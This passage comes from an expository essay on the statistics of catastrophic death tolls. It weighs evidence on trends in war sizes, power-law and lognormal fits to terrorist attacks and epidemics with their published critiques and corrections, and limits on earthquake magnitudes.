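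Spagat objects that treating 2,000 years of warfare as a single unchanging process is a bold assumption. Cirillo and Taleb deny making it, but they rely on something close to it when they compare the recent lull with the average gap over two millennia. According to Fagan and colleagues, Spagat and Pinker argued in a 2016 reply that concluding nothing changed requires an explicit comparison of the periods before and after the Second World War. Several later studies made that comparison.

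Pinker accepted from the start that war sizes have a heavy tail. *The Better Angels of Our Nature* calls a war with 100 million deaths "extremely unlikely" but "not astronomically unlikely". Cirillo and Taleb answer that it is incoherent to claim that violence has fallen while allowing that the risk of extreme events may not have, because extreme events largely determine the average. They are right about expected deaths, but wars could still have become less frequent or typically smaller without any change in the tail, and the evidence is strongest for those two kinds of decline.

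### Evidence from causes

A forecaster can also ask whether anything happened that should have made war less likely. Spagat and his coauthors argue that the Korean War of 1950–1953 changed how the superpowers behaved. North Korea tried to conquer the South, the United States and its allies then tried to take the North, and both attempts failed with enormous loss of life. Before Korea, according to the political scientist Robert Jervis, American leaders had given little serious thought to fighting a limited war. Afterwards, the superpowers still competed around the world but broadly accepted each other's spheres of influence. United Nations peacekeeping, the end of decolonization and the end of the Cold War may have reduced violence later. Pinker also points to democracy, trade and international organizations.

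This history makes a change around 1950 more believable, but Spagat and his coauthors looked to the history after statistical studies had identified the date. Historians could probably find a plausible turning point near many other years. Fagan and colleagues warn that searching for change points to support a theory, or for a theory to support a change point, can bias the results in either direction.

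The causes of peace can also reverse. Clauset mentions that alliances can unravel, democracies can become autocracies and trade ties can weaken, and suggests that globalization may encourage the nationalism that leads to war. In 2015 Spagat called it "far-fetched in the extreme" to imagine Europe descending into another world war. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 started a very large war in Europe. It did not disprove Spagat's claim, but it should reduce confidence in judgments of this kind.

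### The figures for 2025

According to an Uppsala University news release on the latest data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, 65 armed conflicts involved at least one state in 2025, the most in a series that begins in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Thirteen conflicts caused at least 1,000 battle-related deaths during the year, the most since 1992.

Organized violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025. Conflicts involving states killed about 153,600 of them, fighting between groups such as drug cartels killed 14,500, and one-sided attacks killed 76,500 civilians, many of them in Sudan. *Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026), an overview for PRIO, gives a total of more than 255,000, but it also uses Uppsala's data, so it does not independently confirm the first total.

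These figures are evidence against a continuing fall in the number of conflicts between states. They are much weaker evidence about the tail. More conflicts create more opportunities for one to escalate, but a conflict needs only 25 deaths in a year to count, so eight small clashes between states would set the same record as eight major wars.

The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62% of all battle-related deaths that year. That toll alone is several times Clauset's threshold for a large war, which puts the war in the top quarter of his distribution. It is still far from the extreme tail, since at the 2025 rate it would take about 175 years to match the battle deaths of the Second World War.

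The war also rules out Clauset's scenario in which no large wars occur after 2003. But it is consistent with the long peace as he measured it, with a large war every 12.8 years on average. The expected number of large wars between 2004 and 2025 is 1.7 at that rate and 3.6 at the 1823–1939 rate.

The risk per person also remains low by historical standards. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, 244,600 deaths are 3 per 100,000, compared with GiveWell's average of 81 for the twentieth century. GiveWell's figure also includes deaths from famine, but that alone can't explain such a large gap. However, a few terrible years can dominate a century's average, so one year's rate is a poor guide to the long-run risk.

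### Weighting the two models

A forecaster who is unsure whether the process that generates wars has changed can calculate a forecast under each assumption and average the forecasts, weighted by how plausible each assumption is. The table does this for an interstate war at least as large as the Second World War, using Clauset's counts of large wars and his exponent of 0.53. In the last row, the exponent is also assumed to have risen to 0.83, the kind of change that tests would often miss.

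| Assumption about the present | Large wars per century | Share as large as the Second World War | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change since 1823 | 13.3 | 3.3% | 35% |
| Fewer large wars since 1940, same tail | 7.8 | 3.3% | 23% |
| Fewer large wars since 1940, thinner tail | 7.8 | 0.5% | 4% |

The available counts of large wars support different conclusions about whether their rate has halved. Clauset's data include five large wars after 1940, a count that is 5.6 times as likely if the earlier rate halved as if it stayed the same. This ratio somewhat overstates the evidence for a decline, because the observed rate fell by almost exactly half, so no other rate would fit the data much better. Project Mars includes four wars after 1950 that each killed more than 100,000 soldiers, a count that is about twice as likely if the rate stayed the same as if it halved.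 Starting from even odds, the probability that the rate halved is 85% using Clauset's data and 32% using Project Mars.

If the tail stayed the same, this disagreement has little effect on the forecast. Putting 85% of the weight on the lower rate gives a 25% chance of such a war in a century, and putting 32% on it gives 31%. A thinner tail would change the forecast far more, but the evidence for that change is the weakest. Giving half the weight to no change and a quarter to each alternative produces a forecast of about 24%. A forecaster who thinks there is only a 20% chance that nothing changed should still put the risk at 7% or more.

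New years of data can also change the weights. Under the two rates in the table, each decade without a large interstate war multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by about 1.7, and each new large war multiplies them by about 0.6, so one war roughly offsets a decade without one. If the war in Ukraine is the only large interstate war to have begun since 2003, the years from 2004 to 2025 roughly double the odds that the rate has fallen. Those years provide little evidence about whether the tail has thinned, because that depends on wars far larger than the one in Ukraine.

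## The severity of terrorist attacks

The death tolls of terrorist attacks also have a heavy tail, but a lighter one than those of wars. In the data for 1968–2007, the attack on New York on September 11, 2001 killed 2,749 people, and the next deadliest killed about 500. Statisticians disagree about whether the New York attack fits the curve that describes smaller ones. If it does, data on smaller attacks can be used to estimate the chance of catastrophic ones.

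### A finite mean and an infinite variance

In 2007 Clauset and colleagues estimated a tail exponent of 1.38 from 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths. Clauset and Woodard estimated an exponent of 1.4 from the 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths. The table compares Clauset and Woodard's curve with Clauset's curve for interstate wars.

| | Terrorist attacks (a = 1.4) | Interstate wars (a = 0.53) |
|---|---|---|
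| Chance that an event above the threshold is more than ten times the threshold | 4% | 30% |
| Contribution of each tenfold band to the mean, relative to the band below | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Mean | 3.5 times the threshold | Infinite |
| Variance | Infinite | Infinite |

Under the fitted curve, attacks with at least 10 deaths kill 35 people on average. Attacks at least as large as the New York attack account for only about 11% of the expected deaths, so most of the expected deaths come from attacks of sizes that are well represented in the record. But because the variance is infinite, halving the typical error of an average taken from a sample of attacks requires about 11 times as many attacks, instead of the usual four times as many.

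The tail of the distribution has been fairly stable. Clauset and colleagues found that attacks in the tail came 6.9 days apart on average from 1977 to 1997 and 5.3 days apart from 1998 to 2006. The power-law exponent rose from about 1.0 to 1.5 around 1998, but that is when the database began to cover domestic attacks, which tend to be smaller. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) reports that death tolls follow a power law even within single cities.

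The exponent for deaths and injuries combined was 1.02 in the mostly rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and 1.51 elsewhere. Attacks in OECD countries were rarer, but a greater share of them caused very high casualties.

### The chance of an attack as large as the one on New York

Clauset and Woodard give a simple version of the calculation. The New York toll was 274.9 times the threshold of 10 deaths, so:

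chance that one attack in the tail is this large = 274.9^(−1.4) ≈ 0.000385

expected number among 994 attacks = 994 × 0.000385 ≈ 0.38

chance of at least one = 1 − exp(−0.38) ≈ 32%

Starting the same curve at one death lowers the estimate to 18%. That version predicts that 4% of deadly attacks kill at least 10 people, but the actual share was 7.5%.

The bootstrap estimates, from fits that exclude the New York attack, range from 11% for a lognormal to 35% for a power law. A stretched exponential, which falls faster than a power law but more slowly than an exponential, gives 19% (90% interval, 12% to 27%).

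Clauset and Woodard concluded that the attack was not an outlier, because they had decided to call it statistically unlikely only if its chance was below about 1%. Their other checks gave a wider range of estimates. The chance was 53% using the Global Terrorism Database, 56% when they combined separate curves for each type of weapon, and 3% or 23%, depending on the threshold, using only attacks in OECD countries.

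### Objections from other statisticians

*The Annals of Applied Statistics*, which published the paper, printed six replies in 2013, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. In *Editorial*, Paddock (2013) lists the main points of dispute as data quality, the choice of tail model and the assumption that attacks are independent.

The choice of threshold turned out to matter most. Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, again without the New York attack:

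| Threshold | Attacks above it | ξ | Chance of an attack as large as New York's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 853 | 0.56 | 8.9% |
| 50 deaths | 102 | 0.34 | 1% |
| 100 deaths | 33 | −0.03 | Almost zero |

Reich and Porter compare the problem to forecasting extreme rain in the southern United States, where most rain comes from thunderstorms but the worst comes from tropical storms. Data on thunderstorms are of little use for forecasting tropical storms, and they similarly doubt that 853 attacks are comparable to the one on New York.

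The bottom row of the table is less decisive than it looks. Removing the largest event greatly changes a fit to 33 attacks, though it hardly affects a fit to 994. Under the fitted curve, attacks with more than 100 deaths exceed that threshold by about 95 deaths on average, and including the New York attack would raise the average to about 170. If that attack came from the same distribution as the others, leaving it out makes the tail look too thin.

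Mohler (2013) found a similar problem in attacks with explosives, for which the single power law gave a 37% chance. When Mohler let the slope change at 80 deaths, the chance fell to about 4%. But Mohler chose that point by eye, only 43 attacks lie above it, and the improvement in fit was marginal (p = 0.07). Schoenberg (2013) suggested a tapered power law, which ends in an exponential cutoff and under which the New York attack might be an outlier.

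The intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the bootstrap on artificial data in six setups. The 90% intervals contained the true probability about 90% of the time in four of them, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two.

Several commentators reject the assumption that all attacks are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Gill (2013) points out that homegrown terrorism declined in Western Europe while new campaigns began elsewhere. Schoenberg adds that attacks probably cluster in time, as earthquakes do, and that a power law for their sizes is not evidence that attacks are independent. Clustering need not change the expected number of huge attacks, but it lowers the chance of at least one because more of them occur together.

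White (2013) uses the assassinations of American presidents to show how changing rates can mislead forecasters. Three presidents were assassinated between 1865 and 1901. A forecaster in 1902 who relied on the previous 40 years would have expected five more assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), Clauset and Woodard argue that the power law deserves some priority because it is the only one of these curves with a published explanation of how terrorism could produce it. This is a weak reason to prefer it to a lognormal that fits equally well, since nobody had confirmed any such explanation. Their better argument is that flexible curves can overfit when a high threshold leaves few attacks, and that statisticians have no agreed way to compare models fitted to samples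 of different sizes.

### The forecast for 2012–2021

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths in the decade from 2012 to 2021. They used three scenarios for the number of deadly attacks per year:

| Curve | 400 attacks a year | 2,000 a year ("status quo") | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
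| Lognormal | 4% | 19% | 64% |

No single attack in that decade killed as many people. The Islamic State's killings of Yazidis in August 2014 may have had a higher total death toll, but they were spread over many places and days.

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower scores are better. The outcome here is zero, so the status quo forecasts score 0.21 for the power law, 0.09 for the stretched exponential and 0.04 for the lognormal. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The outcome is 1.5 times as likely under the lognormal as under the power law, which is very little evidence for the lognormal. With 10,000 attacks a year, the ratio would be about 6. Attacks became much more frequent in the mid-2010s, so the true ratio is probably between 1.5 and 6.

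The forecast depends more on the number of attacks than on the curve fitted to their severity. Mohler used a model in which the attack rate drifts over time and expected 1,000 to 3,000 attacks in the decade that each kill at least 10 people. The status quo scenario implies about 1,650.

### Attacks with more than 1,000 deaths

Slightly smaller attacks are a better test, because the curves predict more of them. Two possible examples have occurred since 2012. The Islamic State's massacre of captured Iraqi cadets and soldiers at Camp Speicher in June 2014 killed about 1,100 to 1,700 people, and the Hamas-led attack on Israel on October 7, 2023 killed about 1,200.

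At the status quo rate, the power law predicts 3.7 attacks with at least 1,000 deaths between 2012 and 2025. Reich and Porter's curves predict about 1.3 such attacks when the threshold is 10 deaths, 0.4 when it is 50, and 0.002 when it is 100. One such attack would therefore be strong evidence against the curve with the 100-death threshold, and two would fit the heavier-tailed curves reasonably well.

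It is debatable whether October 7 and Camp Speicher belong in the count. The database behind the original forecast counts an attack on one target, in one city, on one day as one event, and it lists the attacks of September 11 as three events. By that rule, October 7 was many separate attacks, none with more than 400 deaths. Camp Speicher was a mass execution of prisoners during a war, which some databases would leave out. If neither counts, the power law's tail looks too heavy, since the chance of seeing no such events when 3.7 are expected is only 2.5%.

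The Institute for Economics & Peace, in *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026), counts 2,944 terrorist incidents and 5,582 deaths in 2025, the lowest figures since 2007. Deaths in Western countries rose to 57. ASIS International's *Terrorism Incidents and Deaths Dropped in 2025* reports no large-scale global attack that year.

If half of those incidents were deadly and the number stayed constant, the original curves would give a 15% (lognormal) to 37% (power law) chance of an attack as large as the one in New York within ten years. The critics' thinner-tailed curves would give a much lower chance. One quiet year is weak evidence about which curves are right.

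### Planning, prevention and group formation

Researchers have proposed two explanations for the power law. In the first, from Clauset and colleagues, the potential death toll of a plot grows exponentially with planning time, while the chance that the plot survives arrest, accident or loss of nerve falls exponentially. The result is a power law whose exponent is the rate at which plots fail divided by the rate at which their potential toll grows. A ratio of 1.4 would match the data. If prevention weakened until the ratio was 1, an attack above the threshold would be about nine times as likely to reach the death toll of the New York attack. The model is crude, but it shows how a change in policing could change the proportion of very deadly attacks as well as the total number.

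The second explanation, by the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues, concerns how groups form. Clauset and Wiegel (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, set out its assumptions:

1. A large, constant pool of people is inclined toward terrorism.
2. Groups of any size can form within it.
3. Two groups merge at a rate proportional to the product of their sizes, which is the number of possible links between their members.
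4. Groups occasionally break up into single individuals.
5. Every group is equally likely to attack, and the death toll is proportional to its size.

In the long run, groups of each size form as fast as they disappear. When merging is much more common than breaking up, the balance equations give 125 pairs, 42 groups of three and 20 groups of four for every 1,000 people on their own. For large groups, the number of size k is proportional to k^(−2.5). The tail exponent is one less than the exponent of this density, so it is 1.5, close to the observed 1.4.

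Clauset and Wiegel generalized the result. The exponent stays the same whether groups break up because of infighting, police action or anything else, but it does depend on how they merge. If the merging rate is proportional to the product of the groups' sizes raised to the power c, the tail exponent is c + 0.5.

The fifth assumption is the least believable for the largest attacks. The size of the group can't explain why ten hijackers killed 2,749 people in New York, or 275 each, while several thousand attackers killed about 1,200 on October 7.

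Evidence from individual conflicts is mixed. *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics* (2023) finds an exponent near 1.5 for the conflict in Colombia. In *Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution* (2024), Huo, Manrique and colleagues predict an exponent of 1.5 when fighters can link up at any distance and 1.0 when they can link only with those nearby. They report that the exponent for Israel and Gaza fell from 1.6 to 1.0 after October 7, when the fighting became concentrated in Gaza and long-range communication became risky. But they also cite estimates from 0.37 to 4.21 for conflicts around the world, a much wider range than they predict.

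Huo and colleagues also fitted the model to the growth of militant channels on the messaging service Telegram, and dated the sudden formation of a giant group to October 6. They fitted it after the attack, which probably attracted many new members, so the result doesn't show that the model could have given a warning.

*Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) allows any exponent from 0.5 to 2.5, depending on how well large groups hold together, and a range that wide is hard to contradict. The estimates for successive periods between 2023 and 2025 were 2.0, 2.3, 1.9, 1.5 and 2.5 in Yemen, and 1.9, 1.9, 1.6 and 2.5 in Syria. The paper suggests that a falling exponent could give early warning of escalation, but it calls the idea tentative and does not test other curves.

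The lowest exponent in each country comes from a period of major battles, so it partly measures the escalation it is supposed to predict. The final rise in Yemen may be an artifact, because that fit starts at one death but uses a formula for continuous quantities, which fails for such small whole numbers. If the true exponent were 1.5, the formula would give about 3.5.

### Other mass violence and unconventional weapons

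*Forecasting the Severity of Mass Public Shootings in the United States* (2021) applies similar methods to 156 shootings from 1976 to 2018. Under mid-range assumptions, it estimates a 35% chance before 2040 of a shooting as deadly as the 2017 one in Las Vegas. The 90% interval is 8% to 72%, so the forecast is even less certain than those for terrorism.

There are too few genocides, and their boundaries are too uncertain, for a comparable fit. They usually appear in lists of other kinds of events. For example, the second-largest event in the Global Terrorism Database up to 2007 is a massacre of 1,180 Tutsi refugees in Rwanda in 1994. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, find similar power-law tails for wars, other human violence and natural disasters, but similar exponents don't mean that the causes are alike.

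Attacks with chemical or biological weapons may need a separate curve from other terrorism. Clauset and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.5 for them, counting injuries as well as deaths, compared with 1.5 for explosives. The estimate comes from only 19 attacks, and the database overstates the toll of the largest. If both this curve and the one for all attacks held at every size, these weapons would account for most attacks with more than about 9,000 casualties, despite being used in only one attack in 570. When Clauset and Woodard counted deaths alone, such weapons had only a 2% chance of producing an attack as deadly as New York's over the 40 years, because attackers rarely used them.

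That low figure depends on the historical mix of weapons. There are practical limits on how many people an attacker can kill with guns and knives, and these limits don't apply to a contagious disease. Few groups have had the skills and materials for unconventional attacks. If technology, including AI, made those skills and materials easier to obtain, we could learn little about the new risk from thousands of past bombings and shootings.

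## The death tolls of epidemics

In 2020, Cirillo and Taleb analyzed a list of 72 epidemics. Four of them, the Black Death, the sixth-century plague of Justinian, the 1918 influenza and HIV/AIDS, account for more than 80% of the deaths. The Black Death alone killed an estimated 137.5 million people, or 39% of the total. The average epidemic killed 4.9 million people, while the median killed 76,000. The tail looks about as heavy as the tail for wars, but the record of epidemics contains far fewer large events.

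### Seventy-two epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 25 epidemics with at least 200,000 deaths. They estimated a shape parameter ξ of 1.62, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.62, close to their 0.67 for armed conflicts. To their knowledge, only wars and firms' losses from operational failures are as erratic as epidemic deaths. They conclude that governments should plan for the worst cases rather than the average outcome of an epidemiological model, because small errors in a model's parameters compound.

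The estimate is much less certain than the one for wars. Its standard error is 0.52, so ξ is only 1.2 standard errors above 1, the value at which the mean becomes infinite. For wars the gap is four standard errors. Cirillo and Taleb say in a footnote that more data could lead to an estimate with a finite mean, though they consider the infinite variance beyond dispute.

As with wars, they tested the result by changing every death toll at random by up to 20% and, separately, by removing between one and seven epidemics. The fits still indicated an infinite mean, but such tests can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 25 large epidemics.

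### Corral's reanalysis

In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2020) fitted two other curves to the same list. A power law with an exponent of 0.34 fitted acceptably, but only for epidemics that killed more than about 33,000 people. A lognormal fitted all 72 epidemics (p = 0.94).

The power-law exponent rose as Corral raised the threshold, reaching 0.45 at about 360,000 deaths and passing 1 at the highest thresholds. A lognormal tail produces this kind of steady rise, whereas the exponent should stay roughly level if the tail is a pure power law. A likelihood-ratio test also favored the lognormal, except when Corral kept only the 21 largest epidemics, which the two curves fitted about equally well.

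That exception is weak evidence for a power law. When Corral simulated lists of 72 epidemics from the lognormal, the same test accepted a power law for, on average, the 23 largest epidemics. The simulated lists also reproduced the patterns in Cirillo and Taleb's diagnostic plots, even though a lognormal has a finite mean. Corral concludes that a power law is possible but not established.

The two sides disagree less about the chance of large epidemics than about the type of curve. The table gives the chance that an epidemic with at least 1,000 deaths exceeds three larger sizes, calculated from the published fits:

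| Curve | More than 10 million deaths | More than 100 million | More than 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, Corral | 6.8% | 1.6% | 0.25% |
| Generalized Pareto, Cirillo and Taleb | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Pure power law, Corral | 8.4% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Share on the list | 6.9% | 1.4% | 0 |

Cirillo and Taleb's curve steepens as death tolls rise, so it stays close to the lognormal curve up to 100 million deaths. The choice between the two curves matters mainly for epidemics larger than the Black Death.

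Even a finite mean can be worryingly high. Under Corral's lognormal distribution, an epidemic that has already killed a million people goes on to kill more than 100 million on average, compared with an average of 21 million for the 18 such epidemics on the list.

Cirillo and Taleb cap the tail of their curve at the world's population to get a finite "shadow mean." Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, objects that no one can tell from the data how a capped tail ends. The possible ways of capping it differ only above about a billion deaths, and a list of 72 epidemics would probably include none that large. Corral puts the chance that it would include one at about 1%, using a power law that starts at 1,000 deaths. With the curve that Cirillo and Taleb fitted above 200,000 deaths, the chance is about 25%.

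### Gaps in the record

Between 735 and 1485, the list contains only the Black Death. Corral found that it omits ten Spanish epidemics between 1283 and 1800 that each killed more than 10,000 people, and suspects that it omits similar numbers from other countries.

Corral repeated the analysis with only the 50 epidemics from 1485 to 2000, which excludes the Black Death. The exponent barely changed, from 0.34 to 0.33. Dividing each toll by the world population at the time gave 0.35. The heavy tail therefore doesn't depend on one medieval estimate, although all three versions of the data probably omit many small epidemics.

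Records are better for single diseases. Campolieti (2021) fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to yearly influenza death rates in the United States from 1900 to 2018 and also found a heavy tail.

### Why epidemics might follow a power law

Corral describes a simple mechanism that could produce a power law. In it, each infected person infects R others on average, and a fixed share of the infected die. If R is below 1, outbreaks die out and their sizes have a thin, exponential tail. If R is above 1, an outbreak either dies out early by chance or keeps growing until something stops it. If R is exactly 1, outbreak sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.5.

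Few diseases would have an R of exactly 1 by chance. But when an epidemic with a higher R kills many people, governments and individuals respond, and R falls. If they relax as deaths decline, R may rise again. R could therefore be near 1 for much of a large epidemic, and control measures could help produce the power law.

The predicted exponent is close to the estimates from the historical list, but the model is highly simplified. If a few people infect very many others, for example, the exponent can be higher. Corral considers a power law reasonable in theory but points out that this doesn't strengthen the statistical evidence for it.

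### Epidemics since 1600

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, started their data in 1600 to avoid the thin medieval record. Instead of severity, they measured intensity, which is an epidemic's deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's duration in years. The 1918 influenza had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year, based on 32 million deaths, compared with 0.33 for COVID-19 by mid-2021. A slow epidemic such as HIV/AIDS can kill tens of millions of people and still have a low intensity.

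They fitted the tail to epidemics before 1946, because vaccines and effective treatments ended many later ones. Their list for 1600–1945 contains 395 epidemics, of which 182 have a known duration and death toll. A generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 1.40 (a tail exponent of 0.71) fits intensities across almost four powers of ten. This exponent is not directly comparable with Cirillo and Taleb's 0.62, which describes total deaths rather than intensities.

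The yearly number of epidemics varied ninefold, so Marani and colleagues let the rate change over time while keeping the distribution of intensities fixed. Their method has four steps:

1. Use the fitted curve to find the chance that a single epidemic stays at or below a given intensity.
2. For a year with n epidemics, raise that chance to the power n. This gives the chance that all of them stay at or below the given intensity.
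3. Average the results over a 20-year period.
4. Subtract the average from 1 to get the yearly chance of at least one more intense epidemic.

Under their curve, each epidemic has about a 0.35% chance of being as intense as the 1918 influenza. The yearly chance is therefore about 0.35% if one epidemic begins each year and about 1% if three do.

The probabilities in the original paper were too high. The dataset's page records that Marani and colleagues found an error in their code, and the journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). The table compares the results that Marani and colleagues first published with the corrected ones:

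| Estimate | First published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza, range since 1600 | 0.27–1.9% | 0.11–0.89% |
| Return period of such an epidemic around 1918 | 91 years | 181 years |
| Return period of such an epidemic today | 400 years | 879 years |
| Return period today of an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 | 59 years | 129 years |
| Return period of an epidemic eight times as intense as COVID-19 | 209 years | 523 years |
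| Chance of the last of these within 100 years | 38% | 17% |

The factor of eight represents COVID-19 without control measures. It comes from modeling in which uncontrolled spread killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. The summary box of the corrected paper still gives the old figure of 38%.

The corrected interval for the 879-year estimate is 730 to 1,081 years, but it accounts only for random errors of up to 50% in the historical intensities. Sampling error in ξ matters more, and is about 0.2 for the 151 epidemics above the threshold. Changing ξ by 0.2 in either direction, with the scale unchanged, gives return periods from about 530 to 1,700 years.

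The rise from 181 to 879 years comes entirely from a fall in the number of epidemics, because the method assumes that the tail never changes. The corrected probabilities imply about 1.6 new epidemics a year around 1918 and one every three years in 2000–2019, but Cirillo and Taleb's list contains 11 epidemics since 2008. The two lists use different rules for what counts as an epidemic, so part of the apparent fall in risk may depend on those rules.

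### Simulated pandemics

A forecaster can also simulate how diseases spread instead of fitting a curve to past death tolls. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues do this in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a chapter for the fourth edition of the global health reference work *Disease Control Priorities*. They first issued the estimates as a working paper in 2023.

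Madhav and colleagues model pandemic influenza, new coronaviruses and viral hemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. For each simulated outbreak, they draw the disease's features and starting conditions from probability distributions based partly on past outbreaks. They then simulate its spread through the world's population, accounting for travel, medical technology, preparedness and control measures. They calculate how often deaths exceed each level across 100,000 simulated versions of the coming year.

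Respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year in the simulations, compared with 26,000 for hemorrhagic fevers. Most respiratory outbreaks are tiny, and half kill about 120 people on average. The 1.4% that kill more than 50 million people account for 68% of the deaths. Madhav and colleagues put the yearly chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3%, but their tables imply a higher figure. COVID-19 had 6.5 million reported deaths by the end of 2022, and the tables give a 4.5% yearly chance of a pandemic with more than 8 million. In the tables, a 2–3% chance corresponds to a threshold of roughly 20 to 35 million deaths.

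The next table compares the simulations with Cirillo and Taleb's curve. The historical column assumes that epidemics with at least 200,000 deaths will keep occurring at their average rate since 1500. Twenty have begun in that time, including COVID-19.

| Deaths | Yearly chance, simulated respiratory pandemics | Yearly chance, historical curve |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| At least 10 million | 4.2% | 0.7% |
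| At least 100 million | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| At least 220 million | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The simulations give a much higher chance of a pandemic with tens of millions of deaths than the historical curve does, but their curve falls faster at higher death tolls. Its power-law exponent is about 0.5 between the 20-year and 50-year events, which kill 5.6 million and 35 million people, and about 2.7 between the 500-year and 1,000-year events, which kill 170 million and 220 million. If that last slope continued, a pandemic with a billion deaths would have a yearly chance of about 1 in 60,000, compared with about 1 in 2,300 on the historical curve.

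Population growth explains part of the difference for moderately large pandemics, since the world had fewer than 500 million people in 1500. But the simulated probabilities are also higher than the estimate by Marani and colleagues, which adjusts for population. A pandemic that killed the same share of humanity as the 1918 influenza would kill about 130 million people today. In the simulations, a pandemic that large has a yearly chance of just under 0.4%, about three times the corrected historical estimate of 0.11%.

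The simulated risk looks somewhat high compared with the last 125 years. At 6.3% a year, we would expect about eight respiratory pandemics that each killed at least a million people, but there were only four, starting in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2019. At that rate, the chance of four or fewer would be about 10%, so the simulations may overstate the risk, or the risk may have been lower for much of the twentieth century. Madhav and colleagues think the risk has been rising.

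The simulated tail is the least reliable part of the curve. The published intervals cover only the randomness of sampling from the catalog, not errors in the model. Madhav and colleagues point out that an enormous pandemic could provoke far stricter control measures than they assume, or cause a social collapse that killed many more people. Some of the code is proprietary, so outside researchers can't fully check the model.

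The model also leaves out several kinds of disease, so its estimates are presented as a lower bound. Of the five deadliest epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list, three were outbreaks of plague and one was HIV/AIDS. The model excludes plague because bacterial infections can be treated, and HIV because it is now endemic. Only the fifth, the 1918 influenza, is a type of disease the model covers. The model also omits pathogens still unknown to science, as HIV once was.

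### What could change the tail

Medicine and sanitation should make the tail thinner than the historical record suggests. Antibiotics can treat plague, the cause of the Black Death, and clean water prevents most cholera. A new virus can still spread for months before a vaccine exists, so the benefit is probably smaller for the diseases that dominate the simulations. Modern measures can also fail, as when fighting disrupted the public health response to the 2018 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

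Travel and dense populations, however, make it harder to contain an outbreak while it is small. In 2003 one person with SARS infected ten others at a Hong Kong hotel. Six of them took international flights, and within days Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto had outbreaks.

More frequent transmission from animals to people raises the number of epidemics without necessarily changing how their sizes are distributed. Marani and colleagues calculate that if new diseases emerged three times as often, the return period of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would fall from 879 years to 292.

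Some of the deadliest epidemics struck populations with no immunity. Cirillo and Taleb list 6.5 million deaths from smallpox in Mexico in 1520, soon after Europeans arrived, and 10 million from the cocoliztli epidemic of 1545–1548. Few populations today are as isolated as those of the Americas were before 1492, so the same diseases could not easily cause such losses again. But almost everyone in the world could lack immunity to a pathogen new to humans.

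Deliberate release of a pathogen could make the tail heavier, and no fit to historical data can measure that effect. The epidemics on these lists are overwhelmingly natural, while an attacker might choose an unusually dangerous pathogen or alter one to make it more dangerous. Madhav and colleagues exclude deliberate and accidental releases because modeling them would require information about the abilities and aims of terrorist groups and about safety practices in individual laboratories.

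## Famines, natural disasters and the pooled record

Seismologists can measure an earthquake even if it kills nobody, so researchers can compare the physical size of natural disasters with their death tolls. The two follow different distributions, because deaths also depend on where people live and how they build.

### Physical limits on earthquakes

Seismic moment, the usual measure of an earthquake's physical size, depends on how much of a fault slips, how far it slips and how stiff the rock is. Magnitude is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, with each extra unit meaning about 32 times as much moment. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, each extra unit of magnitude makes earthquakes rarer by a constant factor, so magnitudes have an exponential tail and moments follow a power law. *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution* (Corral and Serra,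 2019) gives a tail exponent of 0.6 to 0.7, which implies an infinite mean.

That is physically impossible, because the movement of the Earth's plates builds up only a finite amount of strain each year. Seismologists often solve the problem by multiplying the power law by an exponential cutoff:

P(X > x) = (x/u)^(−a) · exp(−(x − u)/M)

Here x is the seismic moment, u is the threshold and M is the "corner" moment. The power law holds well below M, and earthquakes well above it are practically impossible. M is hard to estimate. Corral and Serra used global records from 1977 to mid-2012 and could only place the corner magnitude between 8.6 and 10.2, a factor of about 250 in moment. They expect the range to narrow substantially by the end of the century.

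Estimating the limit from local history can be disastrous. *Tohoku earthquake* (Kagan and Jackson, 2011) reports that Japan's official hazard map assumed a maximum magnitude of about 7.7 for the Tohoku area. The earthquake of March 2011 had a magnitude of 9.1, and with its tsunami it killed nearly 20,000 people. According to *Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts during the Tohoku Sequence* (2012), a statistical fit before the earthquake put the area's corner magnitude at 7.8, just above the largest event then on record, and the same method gave 10.97 afterwards.

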